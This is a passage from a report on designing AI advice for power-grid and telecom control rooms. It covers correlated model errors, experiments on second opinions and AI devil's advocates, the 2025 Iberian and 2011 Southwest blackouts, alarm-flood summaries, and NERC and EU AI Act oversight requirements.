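Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together. With error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong at once is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. This is about ten times the 0.25% chance for independent models.

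If the models give the same answer whenever both are wrong, those errors look like agreement. For two models with the same error rate *p*, the share of the first model's errors that disagreement reveals is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. The table shows the effect on 4,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong. The last row adds a cruder check that is wrong twice as often but uses independent data.

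| Second source | Errors revealed | Errors hidden by agreement | False disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 5% of the time, independent | 190 | 10 | 190 |
| Wrong 5% of the time, correlation 0.5 | 95 | 105 | 95 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, independent | 180 | 20 | 380 |

The crude check reveals almost twice as many errors as the correlated model, but it also gives four times as many false disagreements. It is probably the better choice when a mistake could black out a city, but if bad advice could only waste a little money, the interruptions may do more harm than the errors.

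#### Measured correlations

Language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If one model is used to check another, replacing both with more accurate ones may therefore make the check less effective.

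The 60% figure also shows that the assumption behind the table is somewhat pessimistic. If only 60% of the 105 joint errors matched, the other 42 would appear as disagreements, and the operator would have a clue to 137 of the 200 errors instead of 95.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations between the errors of 15 recent models of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 when 15 openly available models judged whether statements were true. If each model had an error rate of 5%, disagreement between two models would reveal between 51% and 71% of one model's errors at these correlations.

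Buying the second model from another supplier helps only a little. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly.

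Adding more models brings little further benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* models is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

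The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations predicted.

All of these figures come from language models answering test questions, so a grid company would have to measure the overlap between its own tools. It should check in particular whether those tools share inputs, such as the outage record.

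### How do people respond to a second opinion?

A second source helps only if the operator takes its disagreement with the AI seriously without starting to reject good advice too. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three experiments with members of the public. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them.

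In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's opinion on every review. When that person usually agreed with the AI, participants followed wrong AI advice about 12 percentage points less often than people with no second opinion. But they rejected right advice about 6 points more often, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

If those effects carried over to a tool that is right 95% of the time, in 1,000 recommendations people would accept about six fewer wrong ones and reject about 58 more right ones. The second opinion would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did about ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. But the second opinions in this group were right only about 72% of the time. The experiment can't show how a trained operator would respond to a reliable simulation or a call from the crew.

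The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made no significant difference.

In the third, 336 people worked with the AI, and some of them could request a second opinion. Only about a third of those who had this option used it. In one group, the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The 31 people in that group who requested one followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and did not reject significantly more right advice. This is promising, but the group was small and its members had chosen to ask for help. They were also only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%), so an operator can't rely on doubt to decide when to ask.

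#### Agreement can be more persuasive than it should be

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and one on specifications. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no indication that the advice was right. Yet people followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, and seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

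In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, disagreement made people follow the AI less. One possible reason is that the second opinion came from a separate adviser, while participants in the car experiment saw a single combined recommendation from one AI.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time. Three models helped people more than one did, but five helped no more than three. People relied too much on the models when nearly all of them agreed. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

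Both experiments suggest that a display should not highlight agreement among models. Reading "Three of three models agree" could lead an operator to skip a check even if all three models used the same outdated record.

### Should an AI argue against the advice?

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI. A second AI, a language model, acted as devil's advocate. In some groups it argued against the first AI's advice, and in others it argued against the majority's opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

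Groups made slightly more accurate decisions when the devil's advocate challenged the AI throughout the discussion, but the gain was barely statistically significant and came mostly from ordinary cases. No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The devil's advocate also did not reliably help with kinds of cases missing from the AI's training data, where the AI was usually wrong. Those cases are the closest equivalent to a grid in an unusual state.

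An AI assigned to object to every recommendation objects to right and wrong advice alike, so its objection leaves the chance that the recommendation is wrong at 5%, whereas a disagreement between the two correlated models in the earlier table raises that chance to 50%. An assigned devil's advocate is useful only if its argument contains something the operator can check, such as "This plan depends on line C being in service."

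A persuasive argument could also do harm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports, from four experiments, that AI advisers argued as effectively for false claims as for true ones when people were unsure of the answer. Without feedback, people were as easily persuaded by a model that had been wrong every time as by one that had always been right. Grid operators often get no clear feedback either, because the lines may happen to hold after a bad decision. A devil's advocate should therefore list the facts the advice depends on rather than try to win the argument.

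### When a colleague disagrees

People can also be assigned to dissent, but research that Chiang and colleagues cite found that objections work best when the speaker believes them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites work showing that playing devil's advocate can threaten a person's acceptance in the group. A colleague's sincere doubt is more informative than an assigned objection because colleagues don't object to everything.

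But people may express their doubts too weakly, or the person in charge may dismiss them. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. US accident investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to the crew's remarks about fuel, and that the other two officers had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or not made their concern clear. Staff at Enbridge and FirstEnergy also dismissed warnings from colleagues and neighbouring control rooms, although accident reports leave out the warnings that people heeded.

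*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on rank and AI, in which 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", talked in an online chat. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the AI also reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own. Juniors then contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

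The roles lasted only for the experiment, so a real trainee facing a real supervisor might react differently. Still, the result gives a control room reason to be careful about software that passes on people's doubts anonymously. A written rule might work better, such as letting anyone in the room ask for a call to the crew that the supervisor can't refuse. This is an inference from the accidents, and none of the experiments tested such a rule.

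A colleague who has already seen the AI's answer is also a weaker check. Chiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups followed wrong AI advice more than individuals did. Before acting on advice that could do serious harm, the operator could ask a colleague, "Which lines into the city are in service tonight, and how do you know?" The colleague should answer before seeing the recommendation.

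### How to show a disagreement

In the three-line example, the AI recommends shutting down a city station, but the meter on line C reads zero. The screen could replace the recommendation with this message:

"Line C's status is disputed. The AI's record shows it in service, last confirmed at 18:00 yesterday, but the flow meter reads 0 MW. Call the crew. If this is unresolved by 15:30, keep the running station on and start the second one."

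No experiment described here tested this message on grid operators. It combines several choices, some of which have more evidence behind them than others.

**A warning should show what the sources disagree about and what would settle it.** If it says only that "two models disagree", the operator has to work out why. Mishra and colleagues found that people made no use of a disagreement reported without explanation, and they suggest explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability. The recommendation to name the call that would settle the matter is this report's own inference.

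The screen must show evidence that could contradict the AI's advice. Listing sources can make people rely less on wrong answers, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect among 308 people when the AI's explanation contradicted itself. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation and only 35% of wrong advice with one. A link that only supports the AI's answer can make an error more convincing. The meter on line C is a better test because its reading could show that the AI is wrong.

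**Similar models should not be combined by vote.** If three models use the outdated record and one meter reads zero, the vote would be three to one for shutting down the station. The measurements of shared errors are good evidence against such votes among language models. Applying this to grid tools is an inference, but a safe one when the tools share a record.

**A second source should interrupt only when the disagreement changes the decision.** Suppose one model predicts a peak of 118 MW and another predicts 124 MW. With C out, either peak would overload the last line after another failure, so the operator should start the second station in both cases. The system should log the difference without interrupting. It should still interrupt when the sources disagree about the reason for an action, because an operator who believes the wrong reason may later undo the action. This rule is also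 an inference, though it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that disagreement made people reject good advice.

**Operators should have a safe default.** Suppose the cautious plan costs $5,000 more than the AI's plan, and following the AI costs $200,000 on average if line C is out. The cautious plan is cheaper on average whenever the chance that C is out exceeds 2.5%. A disagreement between two equally accurate sources puts that chance at about 50%, so the operator should take the cautious plan if nobody can reach the crew in time. This conclusion depends on the company's own costs.

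Sometimes no action is clearly safe, for example when one plan risks an overload and the other means cutting off customers. The message should then name the person who decides, such as the reliability coordinator, and give the deadline.

### Does dissent take too much time?

Disagreements add work for people who may already be overloaded. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people took longer when the second opinion often contradicted the AI. Chiang and colleagues' groups wrote about 200 words more when the devil's advocate challenged the AI throughout the discussion, and they rated their own performance lowest even though they performed best. In the *Conversational Agents* study, one participant thought it was better to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same.

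The extra work can be small if the software interrupts only when it finds a real conflict. At ten recommendations a shift, the 4,000 recommendations in the earlier example would take 400 shifts. The two correlated models would disagree 190 times, or about once every two shifts. At five minutes per check, operators would spend 16 hours on those disagreements, compared with 333 hours if they checked every recommendation. They would find an error in the AI's advice in half of the disagreements.

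The crude independent check would interrupt operators 560 times, or about three times every two shifts, and take 47 hours in total. Operators could still manage that on a normal day, but not during an alarm flood. The company could reserve this check for advice to shut down a station or take a line out of service.

Fewer checks also mean that some errors get through. When the correlated models agree, their advice is still wrong about 2.8% of the time, so the operator should still call the crew before every station shutdown.

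The software should run the second check before it displays the advice, so that the operator learns of any conflict while there is still time to call the crew.

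## Can AI help when events move faster than an operator can check?

AI advice is most useful before a grid starts to collapse. An operator needs several minutes to call a crew or run a study, and some failures happen faster than that. A blackout in Arizona and Southern California in 2011 took 11 minutes from the first failure to the last, and the final collapse in Spain and Portugal in 2025 took less than 90 seconds. But both grids had been vulnerable for much longer, and their operators had time to act before the collapse.

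### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power at 12:33 that day, some for up to 16 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, calls this the first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

A heavily loaded power line lowers the voltage around it, and a lightly loaded one raises it. If the voltage rises too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves. Large conventional generators can hold it down automatically. Operators can also lower it by connecting coils called shunt reactors, but in Spain they had to do this by hand. Spanish wind and solar plants mostly did not respond to voltage. They helped to lower it in fixed proportion to their output, so they helped less whenever their output fell.

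| Time | State of the grid | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| Night before | A power station needed for voltage control in the southwest becomes unavailable | About half a day |
| 10:30–11:15 | Voltage swings widely, and some large customers disconnect | Up to two hours |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate across Spain and Portugal | Half an hour |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation involves much of Europe | 10 to 13 minutes |
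| 12:22–12:32 | The oscillation has died down, and voltage settles below 420 kV | Up to 10 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb | 57 seconds before the first large disconnection |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada | 19 seconds before the next |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW disconnects | None |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | None |

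*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes three measures taken in response to both oscillations by operators at Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission company. The operators reconnected ten lines to strengthen the network, which spread the power over more lines and reduced the load on each. They also reduced exports to France, which lowered the load further, and disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations. These measures damped the oscillations, but all three raised the voltage.

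The operators also set a direct-current link to France to carry constant power. This didn't affect the voltage, but the link kept exporting power while Spain was losing power stations.

The operators were changing the grid faster than their software could analyze it. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counts more than 100 manual switching actions on the morning of the incident. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so its latest result may already have been out of date. The public reports do not identify the tools in the Spanish control room or show whether any of them predicted the rise in voltage.

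The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, whose own power stations' performance is part of the dispute, paid for EPRI's review. The switching counts draw on ENTSO-E's earlier factual report, so they are more reliable than EPRI's criticism of the operators. In response to that factual report, Red Eléctrica (2025) said its measures followed an established protocol and left the voltage within limits, and ENTSO-E agrees on both points. Red Eléctrica (2026) also argues that the final report found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. However, the panel did not set out to assign liability, so its report can't settle that question.

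A voltage within limits was not necessarily safe. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on lines designed for 400 kV, and some power stations had to stay connected only up to that value. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some disconnected before the voltage reached that limit because their protection settings were wrong. As with the N-1 rule, the operators needed to know what would happen after the next disturbance, and they could not learn this from the present readings.

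#### The last 90 seconds

From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and so did less to hold the voltage down. Small plants and rooftop panels disconnected. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which caused more disconnections. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the full report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

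When the voltage began to rise, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because each reactor required a decision and a manual command. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for power shortages. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to push high voltage even higher.

No AI recommendation could have helped during those seconds if a person had to read it, check it and then switch reactors by hand. Before 12:32, a tool might have warned that the grid had too little capacity left to absorb a rise in voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more of this capacity could have prevented the cascade. But that warning would have required data on the power stations' actual protection settings and the behaviour of rooftop panels, which grid operators mostly could not see.

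A warning would also have helped only if someone had the authority to act on it. EPRI reviewed recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and a local network operator. Red Eléctrica's operators already knew that the south was short of generators able to control voltage, and they said the market's cheapest-first order made it harder to get more. EPRI also asks why nobody restarted hydroelectric stations, which start quickly and had been running earlier that morning. An AI tool that listed such options with their costs might have helped if the operators were free to choose one.

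### Arizona and Southern California, 8 September 2011

The 2011 blackout cut power to about 2.7 million customers. FERC and NERC (2012), the US energy regulator and the grid reliability body, traced it to a technician in Arizona who skipped a step while isolating equipment. The mistake disconnected a major line carrying power toward San Diego at 15:27:39. The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of one line, but the grid was not meeting that rule.

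Most of the power this line had carried moved to five lines that enter San Diego from the north. About 23% moved to smaller networks, including that of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the California desert. The load on two of IID's transformers jumped from about 83% of their normal rating to 130%. Their protection was set to disconnect them at 127%, and both were out within 40 seconds. That setting was only 17 percentage points above their emergency rating of 110%, which left operators very little time to relieve an overload.

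Forty-four minutes before the line failed, IID's contingency analysis showed that losing one of these transformers would overload the other beyond its disconnection point. A rough mental check gives the same answer, since 83% + 83% is 166%. Some of that power would have taken other routes, but the margin is large. The operator did not see the result because the display was not in view and its alarms made no sound.

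The warning was about losing a transformer, but the first failure was a line in another company's area. FERC and NERC conclude that reducing the load on the transformers would have lessened the effects of that failure too. The software's advice was correct and came with time to spare, but it didn't help because of where it appeared. IID now requires its operators to keep the display visible at all times.

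After the transformers disconnected, about ten minutes remained before the blackout. More than 100 notable events occurred during the 11-minute disturbance. The region's reliability coordinator gave no orders, and the companies took only limited action. Then an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant detected that the current on the five northern lines had stayed above 8,000 amps. It separated San Diego from the grid to the north, and the whole area lost power in less than 30 seconds.

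Ten minutes might be enough for live AI advice, but the information available during those minutes was poor. Three seconds after the line failed, the load on IID's transformers exceeded the meters' range, making the readings inaccurate. IID could not see in real time that the Arizona line was out. The Arizona company told the reliability coordinator that it would soon have the line back, unaware that the electrical conditions at the two ends had become too different to reconnect it. An AI tool using these reports would have had an inaccurate transformer load and a mistaken report that the line would soon be back.

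The AI tool would also have needed to account for the automatic scheme. None of the companies, including the scheme's owner, had studied how it would affect the wider grid. If the AI's model had also omitted those effects, the tool could have recommended a plan that kept every line within its rating but did not prevent the blackout in San Diego.

### How much time does each decision leave?

Koster and colleagues proposed designs for TenneT that divide congestion decisions into three timeframes. As the event approaches, forecasts become more certain but less time remains to decide, so the operator and the AI would share the work differently in each timeframe.

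| Timeframe | Uncertainty of forecasts | Time pressure | What the operator would do | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High | Low | Compare forecasts and look for a plan that works under several | Calculate plans for each chosen forecast and test them against the others |
| Intraday | Medium | Medium | Fix part of a plan, examine what congestion remains, and add further steps | Recalculate with those parts fixed, then monitor the plan as forecasts change |
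| Real time | Low | High | Narrow the search to one region and choose a plan | Report the failure and quickly calculate remedies |

If one plan works under two forecasts, the operator can keep it in reserve and wait. The software then alerts the operator if the plan would not work under a later forecast.

In real time, the operator starts with the remedies already prepared for the failure. The AI has up to five minutes to test them against the latest data and a possible second failure. That limit is reasonable when a line can carry the overload for half an hour, but five minutes is nearly half the time the 2011 blackout took to unfold and several times as long as the final collapse in Spain.

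These designs have not yet been tested with operators. They deal with uncertainty in forecasts, which falls as an event approaches. But uncertainty about the present state of the grid can rise sharply once equipment starts to fail, as it did in 2011 when meters went off the scale. Real-time advice may therefore be least reliable when the table suggests that uncertainty is low.

### Using software to reduce an alarm flood

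In an emergency, operators have to find out what has failed before they can decide what to do. Telecom networks are a clear example of how hard this is, because many devices depend on the same link. Suppose a digger cuts a fibre serving 300 mobile masts, and the equipment at and behind each mast raises eight alarms (both numbers are invented). The operator receives 2,400 alarms within minutes. Ten alarms in ten minutes already counts as a flood. Reading them all would take nearly 33 hours at 49 seconds per alarm, an estimate made for refinery operators.

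Software can shorten the list in three ways.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that are expected given what the equipment is doing. If a mast is switched off for maintenance, the software hides its "no signal" alarm. In a grid control room, it would hide a zero-flow alarm from a line that is out for repair. This is simple and predictable, but it depends on an accurate record of what is switched off. If line C has returned to service and the record still shows it as out, the software will hide an alarm that matters.

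To group alarms by cause, the software uses a map of which devices depend on which. It collects the alarms that arrive within, say, two minutes and looks for a component that all the affected devices share. It then checks that devices with other connections are still working. The operator sees one entry, "Fibre 12 cut: 2,400 alarms from 300 masts", and can open it to see the individual alarms. If engineers have moved some masts to another fibre without updating the map, the software may identify the wrong link as the cause.

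AI diagnosis compares the alarms with past faults, equipment logs, recent changes and perhaps engineers' notes. It can suggest causes that no rule covers, such as a software update that makes routers fail one after another. A language model can also explain its suggestion in a sentence. But the diagnosis is an inference, and an operator who accepts a wrong one may send a crew to the wrong place while the real fault continues.

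A company can start with the first two methods, since engineers can test each method's rules one by one, and use AI for the alarms those methods can't explain. Errors will then be easier to trace, and the AI will have fewer chances to make them.

#### How a summary can hide a second fault

Suppose that mast 117, one of the 300, loses mains power at about the time of the fibre cut. Its battery lasts three hours, and the fibre repair takes five. If the summary correctly identifies the fibre cut but attributes every fault at the 300 masts to it, nobody arranges a generator for mast 117. When the fibre is working again, the other 299 masts come back, but mast 117 stays down because it has no power.

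If the power alarm reaches the control room, the software can catch this by comparing the alarms it received with those the fibre cut should have caused. A cut fibre explains "no connection" at mast 117 but not "mains power lost". The display should leave that alarm outside the group:

"Fibre 12 cut: explains 2,400 of 2,401 alarms. Not explained: mains power lost at mast 117."

A program that groups alarms only by time and place would group the power alarm with the rest. A language model asked for a short summary might do the same, because one alarm in 2,401 looks like a detail.

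The cut fibre may also have been the only route for the power alarm, in which case no power alarm arrives to be left outside the group. The summary then has to include what is unknown, for example "Power status unknown at 300 masts", so that the operator can ask the electricity company whether the area has an outage. Without that line, the operator may take the lack of power alarms to mean that the power is on, which is an error of omission.

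Planned work creates the same risk, as in the Optus outage. Software should group under "planned upgrade" only the alarms that engineers listed in advance, and leave any others on the main list.

#### What a diagnosis score leaves out

An accuracy figure may not show whether a tool misses second faults. Suppose a company tests a tool on 1,000 past alarm floods, 50 of which were caused by two separate faults. The tool always names one fault, and in 960 cases that fault is real. The company could report 96% accuracy, even though the tool missed at least one fault in each of the 50 floods that had two.

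A buyer should therefore ask which dataset a score is based on, whether it included cases with two simultaneous faults, and how often the tool found both. The buyer should also ask whether the tool chose from a short list of possible causes or had to work out the cause from raw alarms, which is much harder. Faults from the company's own network, recorded after the tool's training ended, are the fairest test. Without standard tests, scores from different suppliers are hard to compare.

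#### Do shorter alarm lists help?

The experiments with alarm displays described earlier give only modest support for the idea that AI can help in these situations, especially for professional operators. Those displays sorted or removed alarms by fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about software that names a cause. The experiments also involved far fewer alarms than a telecom network can produce. Nobody can read 2,400 alarms one at a time, so some grouping is unavoidable. It is still unclear how well operators notice a fault that the group does not explain, but a company can test this by adding a second fault to a simulated alarm flood.

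### Automatic rules, prepared plans or live advice?

In the three-line example, suppose it is 19:00, line C is out and nobody has started the city station. Lines A and B carry 60 MW each. Line A fails, and B now carries 120 MW, or 120% of its limit. Assume B can carry this load for ten minutes before it disconnects and the city loses power. Cutting off customers who use 25 MW would bring B down to 95 MW.

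The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Automatic rule | Plan prepared that afternoon | Live AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Under a second | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Calculate a remedy | Done in advance | Done in advance | 5 minutes |
| Check it | Done in advance | 1 minute, to confirm that conditions still match | 5 minutes |
| Carry it out | Seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
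| Total | Seconds | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The prepared plan works with five minutes to spare. Using live advice takes four minutes too long, and the check is the only step the operator can easily shorten. Cutting the check from five minutes to one makes up the time, but the operator then saves the city only if the advice happens to be right.

A faster AI would help here only if the company left the saved time for the check. If the AI calculated the remedy in ten seconds, the total would drop to just over nine minutes, including the full check. If B could carry the overload for only one minute, neither the plan nor live advice would be quick enough, and only an automatic rule could prevent a blackout.

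#### Automatic protection with fixed rules

Automatic rules are the only realistic choice when a response must come within seconds. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, and EPRI reports that the French company RTE already has it on about half of its voltage-control equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. This is only one event, but it is similar enough to the Iberian blackout to be useful evidence.

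Both blackouts also involved badly chosen rules. IID's protection disconnected its transformers too readily, the San Onofre scheme separated a whole city, and some Spanish power stations disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. Each device acted on its own reading, and together they spread the failure. Engineers can study a fixed rule in advance, but this helps only if they do so. FERC and NERC recommend studying such schemes periodically, including what happens if they operate by mistake.

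AI can help with those studies by searching thousands of simulated evenings for cases where two automatic rules work against each other. Engineers would have time to confirm anything it found. A missed case would remain dangerous, so the search should supplement the engineers' own studies.

#### Plans checked in advance

A prepared plan suits failures that leave between a few minutes and half an hour to respond. The operator and colleagues can examine the plan beforehand without pressure, call the crew, and ask the reliability coordinator for approval. When the failure comes, they only have to confirm that the plan still fits.

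The Iberian blackout is a strong warning about that last step. The French and Spanish companies had a shared, prepared plan for reducing oscillations. The plan worked, but it also raised the voltage on a grid that had little room for an increase. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, concludes that companies should look for unintended effects of established procedures as the grid changes. EPRI adds that planners should test the combined effect of reconnecting many lines and switching many reactors, since each action may be harmless alone.

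A plan should therefore include its own limits. For the city, it might read:

"If A or B fails, cut 25 MW at the north substation. This advice is valid if C is out, total flow is below 125 MW, and the north substation is supplying at least 25 MW. It was last confirmed at 18:55."

At 125 MW, the cut would leave exactly 100 MW on the remaining line. Software can check these conditions every minute and warn the operator when one no longer holds, while there is still time to prepare another plan. This seems the best use of AI for fast events, because the AI does the searching and rechecking beforehand, when the operator has time to check its work. The recommendation is an inference from the two blackouts and from how long the checks take, since nobody has yet compared these approaches in an experiment with grid operators.

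Operators can't review a plan for every pair of failures. A network with 500 important elements has 500 possible single failures but 124,750 possible pairs (500 × 499 / 2), so the software has to select the pairs that would do the most harm. A cascade may still begin with a combination it didn't select.

#### Live advice

Live advice is most valuable when operators face an event nobody planned for and have at least 10 or 15 minutes to respond. Searching for a remedy by hand may take too long, so even an imperfect suggestion could be better than none. In 2011, operators had no workable plan for their situation, and advice to reduce the flow into San Diego might have given them a chance.

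But an unplanned situation is also likely to be unfamiliar to the AI, and its data may be changing or wrong. The tool should show the age of the readings, mark any meter that has reached the top of its scale, and withhold a remedy if it cannot establish which equipment is in service. It should also favour actions that are easy to reverse. EPRI notes that operators commonly wait between switching actions to see what each one does. Where time allows, live advice should likewise come one step at a time, with the tool recalculating after each step.

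### Is a check of a few seconds a formality?

Some companies may want the AI to propose an emergency action and give the operator ten seconds to approve or reject it. The operator would formally be in charge but could judge only whether the proposal looks sensible, because ten seconds is too short to run a simulation or phone a crew. The pilots who received wrong commands about icing had little time to check them, and they stalled more often than pilots with no aid.

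A hurried check can make decisions worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 emergencies, and operators with ten seconds to check reject 10% of its wrong proposals and 3% of its right ones. They stop five bad actions and about 28 good ones. Even ignoring the harm done by the ten-second delay, the check is worthwhile only if taking a bad action does nearly six times as much harm as failing to take a good one.

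A company should still keep the operator's veto when there is too little time to check the AI's advice. An operator may have information that the AI lacks, for example that a crew is working on the line it is about to switch on. Recognising this takes a second or two, and the veto could save a life. Experienced operators also work largely by recognising patterns, so their quick judgement is better than a guess.

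However, the company should not count the veto as a safeguard against the AI's ordinary errors. If operators will approve nearly every proposal, the company should test the system as thoroughly as one that acts alone. It should also limit such a system to actions that engineers have studied in advance, which makes the system much like an automatic rule.

The operator can make a more useful decision earlier. At 18:00, an hour before the peak, the software could prompt the operator to decide whether to switch on the automatic rule for tonight. It could show which lines the rule assumes are in service, which customers the rule would cut off and which readings would trigger it. The operator would have time to call the crew on line C before deciding. If conditions later changed, the software would switch the rule off and alert the operator at once, because an operator who believed the rule was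 still on would have no reason to prepare anything else.

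## What do standards and laws require of AI advice?

No binding rule specifies how grid or telecom companies must present AI advice so that operators can catch its errors. North American grid companies must notify their operators when the alarm program fails, and European law will require human oversight of some AI tools from December 2027. The most detailed design rules are for nuclear control rooms, and grid companies don't have to follow them. The alarm standards described earlier (EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) set targets for alarms, not for AI advice.

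### Grid standards in North America

Two of NERC's binding standards cover real-time monitoring. TOP-010 applies to transmission operators and balancing authorities, which keep supply equal to demand in their areas, and IRO-018 applies to reliability coordinators. The current versions, TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i), have been in effect in the United States since April 2018. In its petition for their approval, NERC listed the reports on the 2003 and 2011 blackouts among those it had considered.

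NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires each company to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its operators when the alarm processor has failed, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of reliability coordinators. FirstEnergy's operators got no such notice in 2003, when the failed servers paged only the IT staff.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. A heartbeat monitor checks for a regular signal from the alarm program and notifies the operator if the signal stops. The monitor can be part of the monitoring system or separate from it.

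A heartbeat can still miss a program that sends its signal but produces no alarms. The dummy measurement described earlier would detect that fault, but neither standard requires one. A company can show an auditor its operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications as evidence of compliance, although a specification shows only that the company has a monitor, not that it works.

TOP-010 also requires companies to judge the quality of their real-time data and to show it to operators. An early draft, NERC's *TOP-010-1* (2015), listed four signs of doubtful data:

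- values outside a set range
- analog measurements that have not updated in time
- values that someone has typed in over live readings
- anything else identified as invalid or suspect

In the three-line example, the third sign would warn the operator if someone had entered line C's wrong status by hand. The second sign would not, because it covers measurements such as flows, not breaker positions.

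Companies must do the same for the quality of their analysis. NERC's rationale suggests checking whether a calculation reached a solution and how much its results differ from live measurements. That comparison would expose the error about line C, whose meter reads zero.

Neither standard mentions AI, so whether they apply to an AI tool depends on what the tool does. Software that filters the alarm list is arguably part of the alarm processor, so operators would have to know when it failed. But a tool that warns at 15:00 of an overload at 19:00 does not process alarms. It probably isn't part of a real-time assessment either, because that covers present conditions and failures that could happen now. The tool could stop working without notice and the company would still comply with both standards.

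NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, it describes rapid growth in research and new products, and the increasing complexity of grid operation. The white paper isn't binding, so an auditor can't penalise a company for ignoring it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main safety duties to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A large company that breaches those duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

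#### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system, including its display, so that people can oversee it effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
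- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it so that it stops safely

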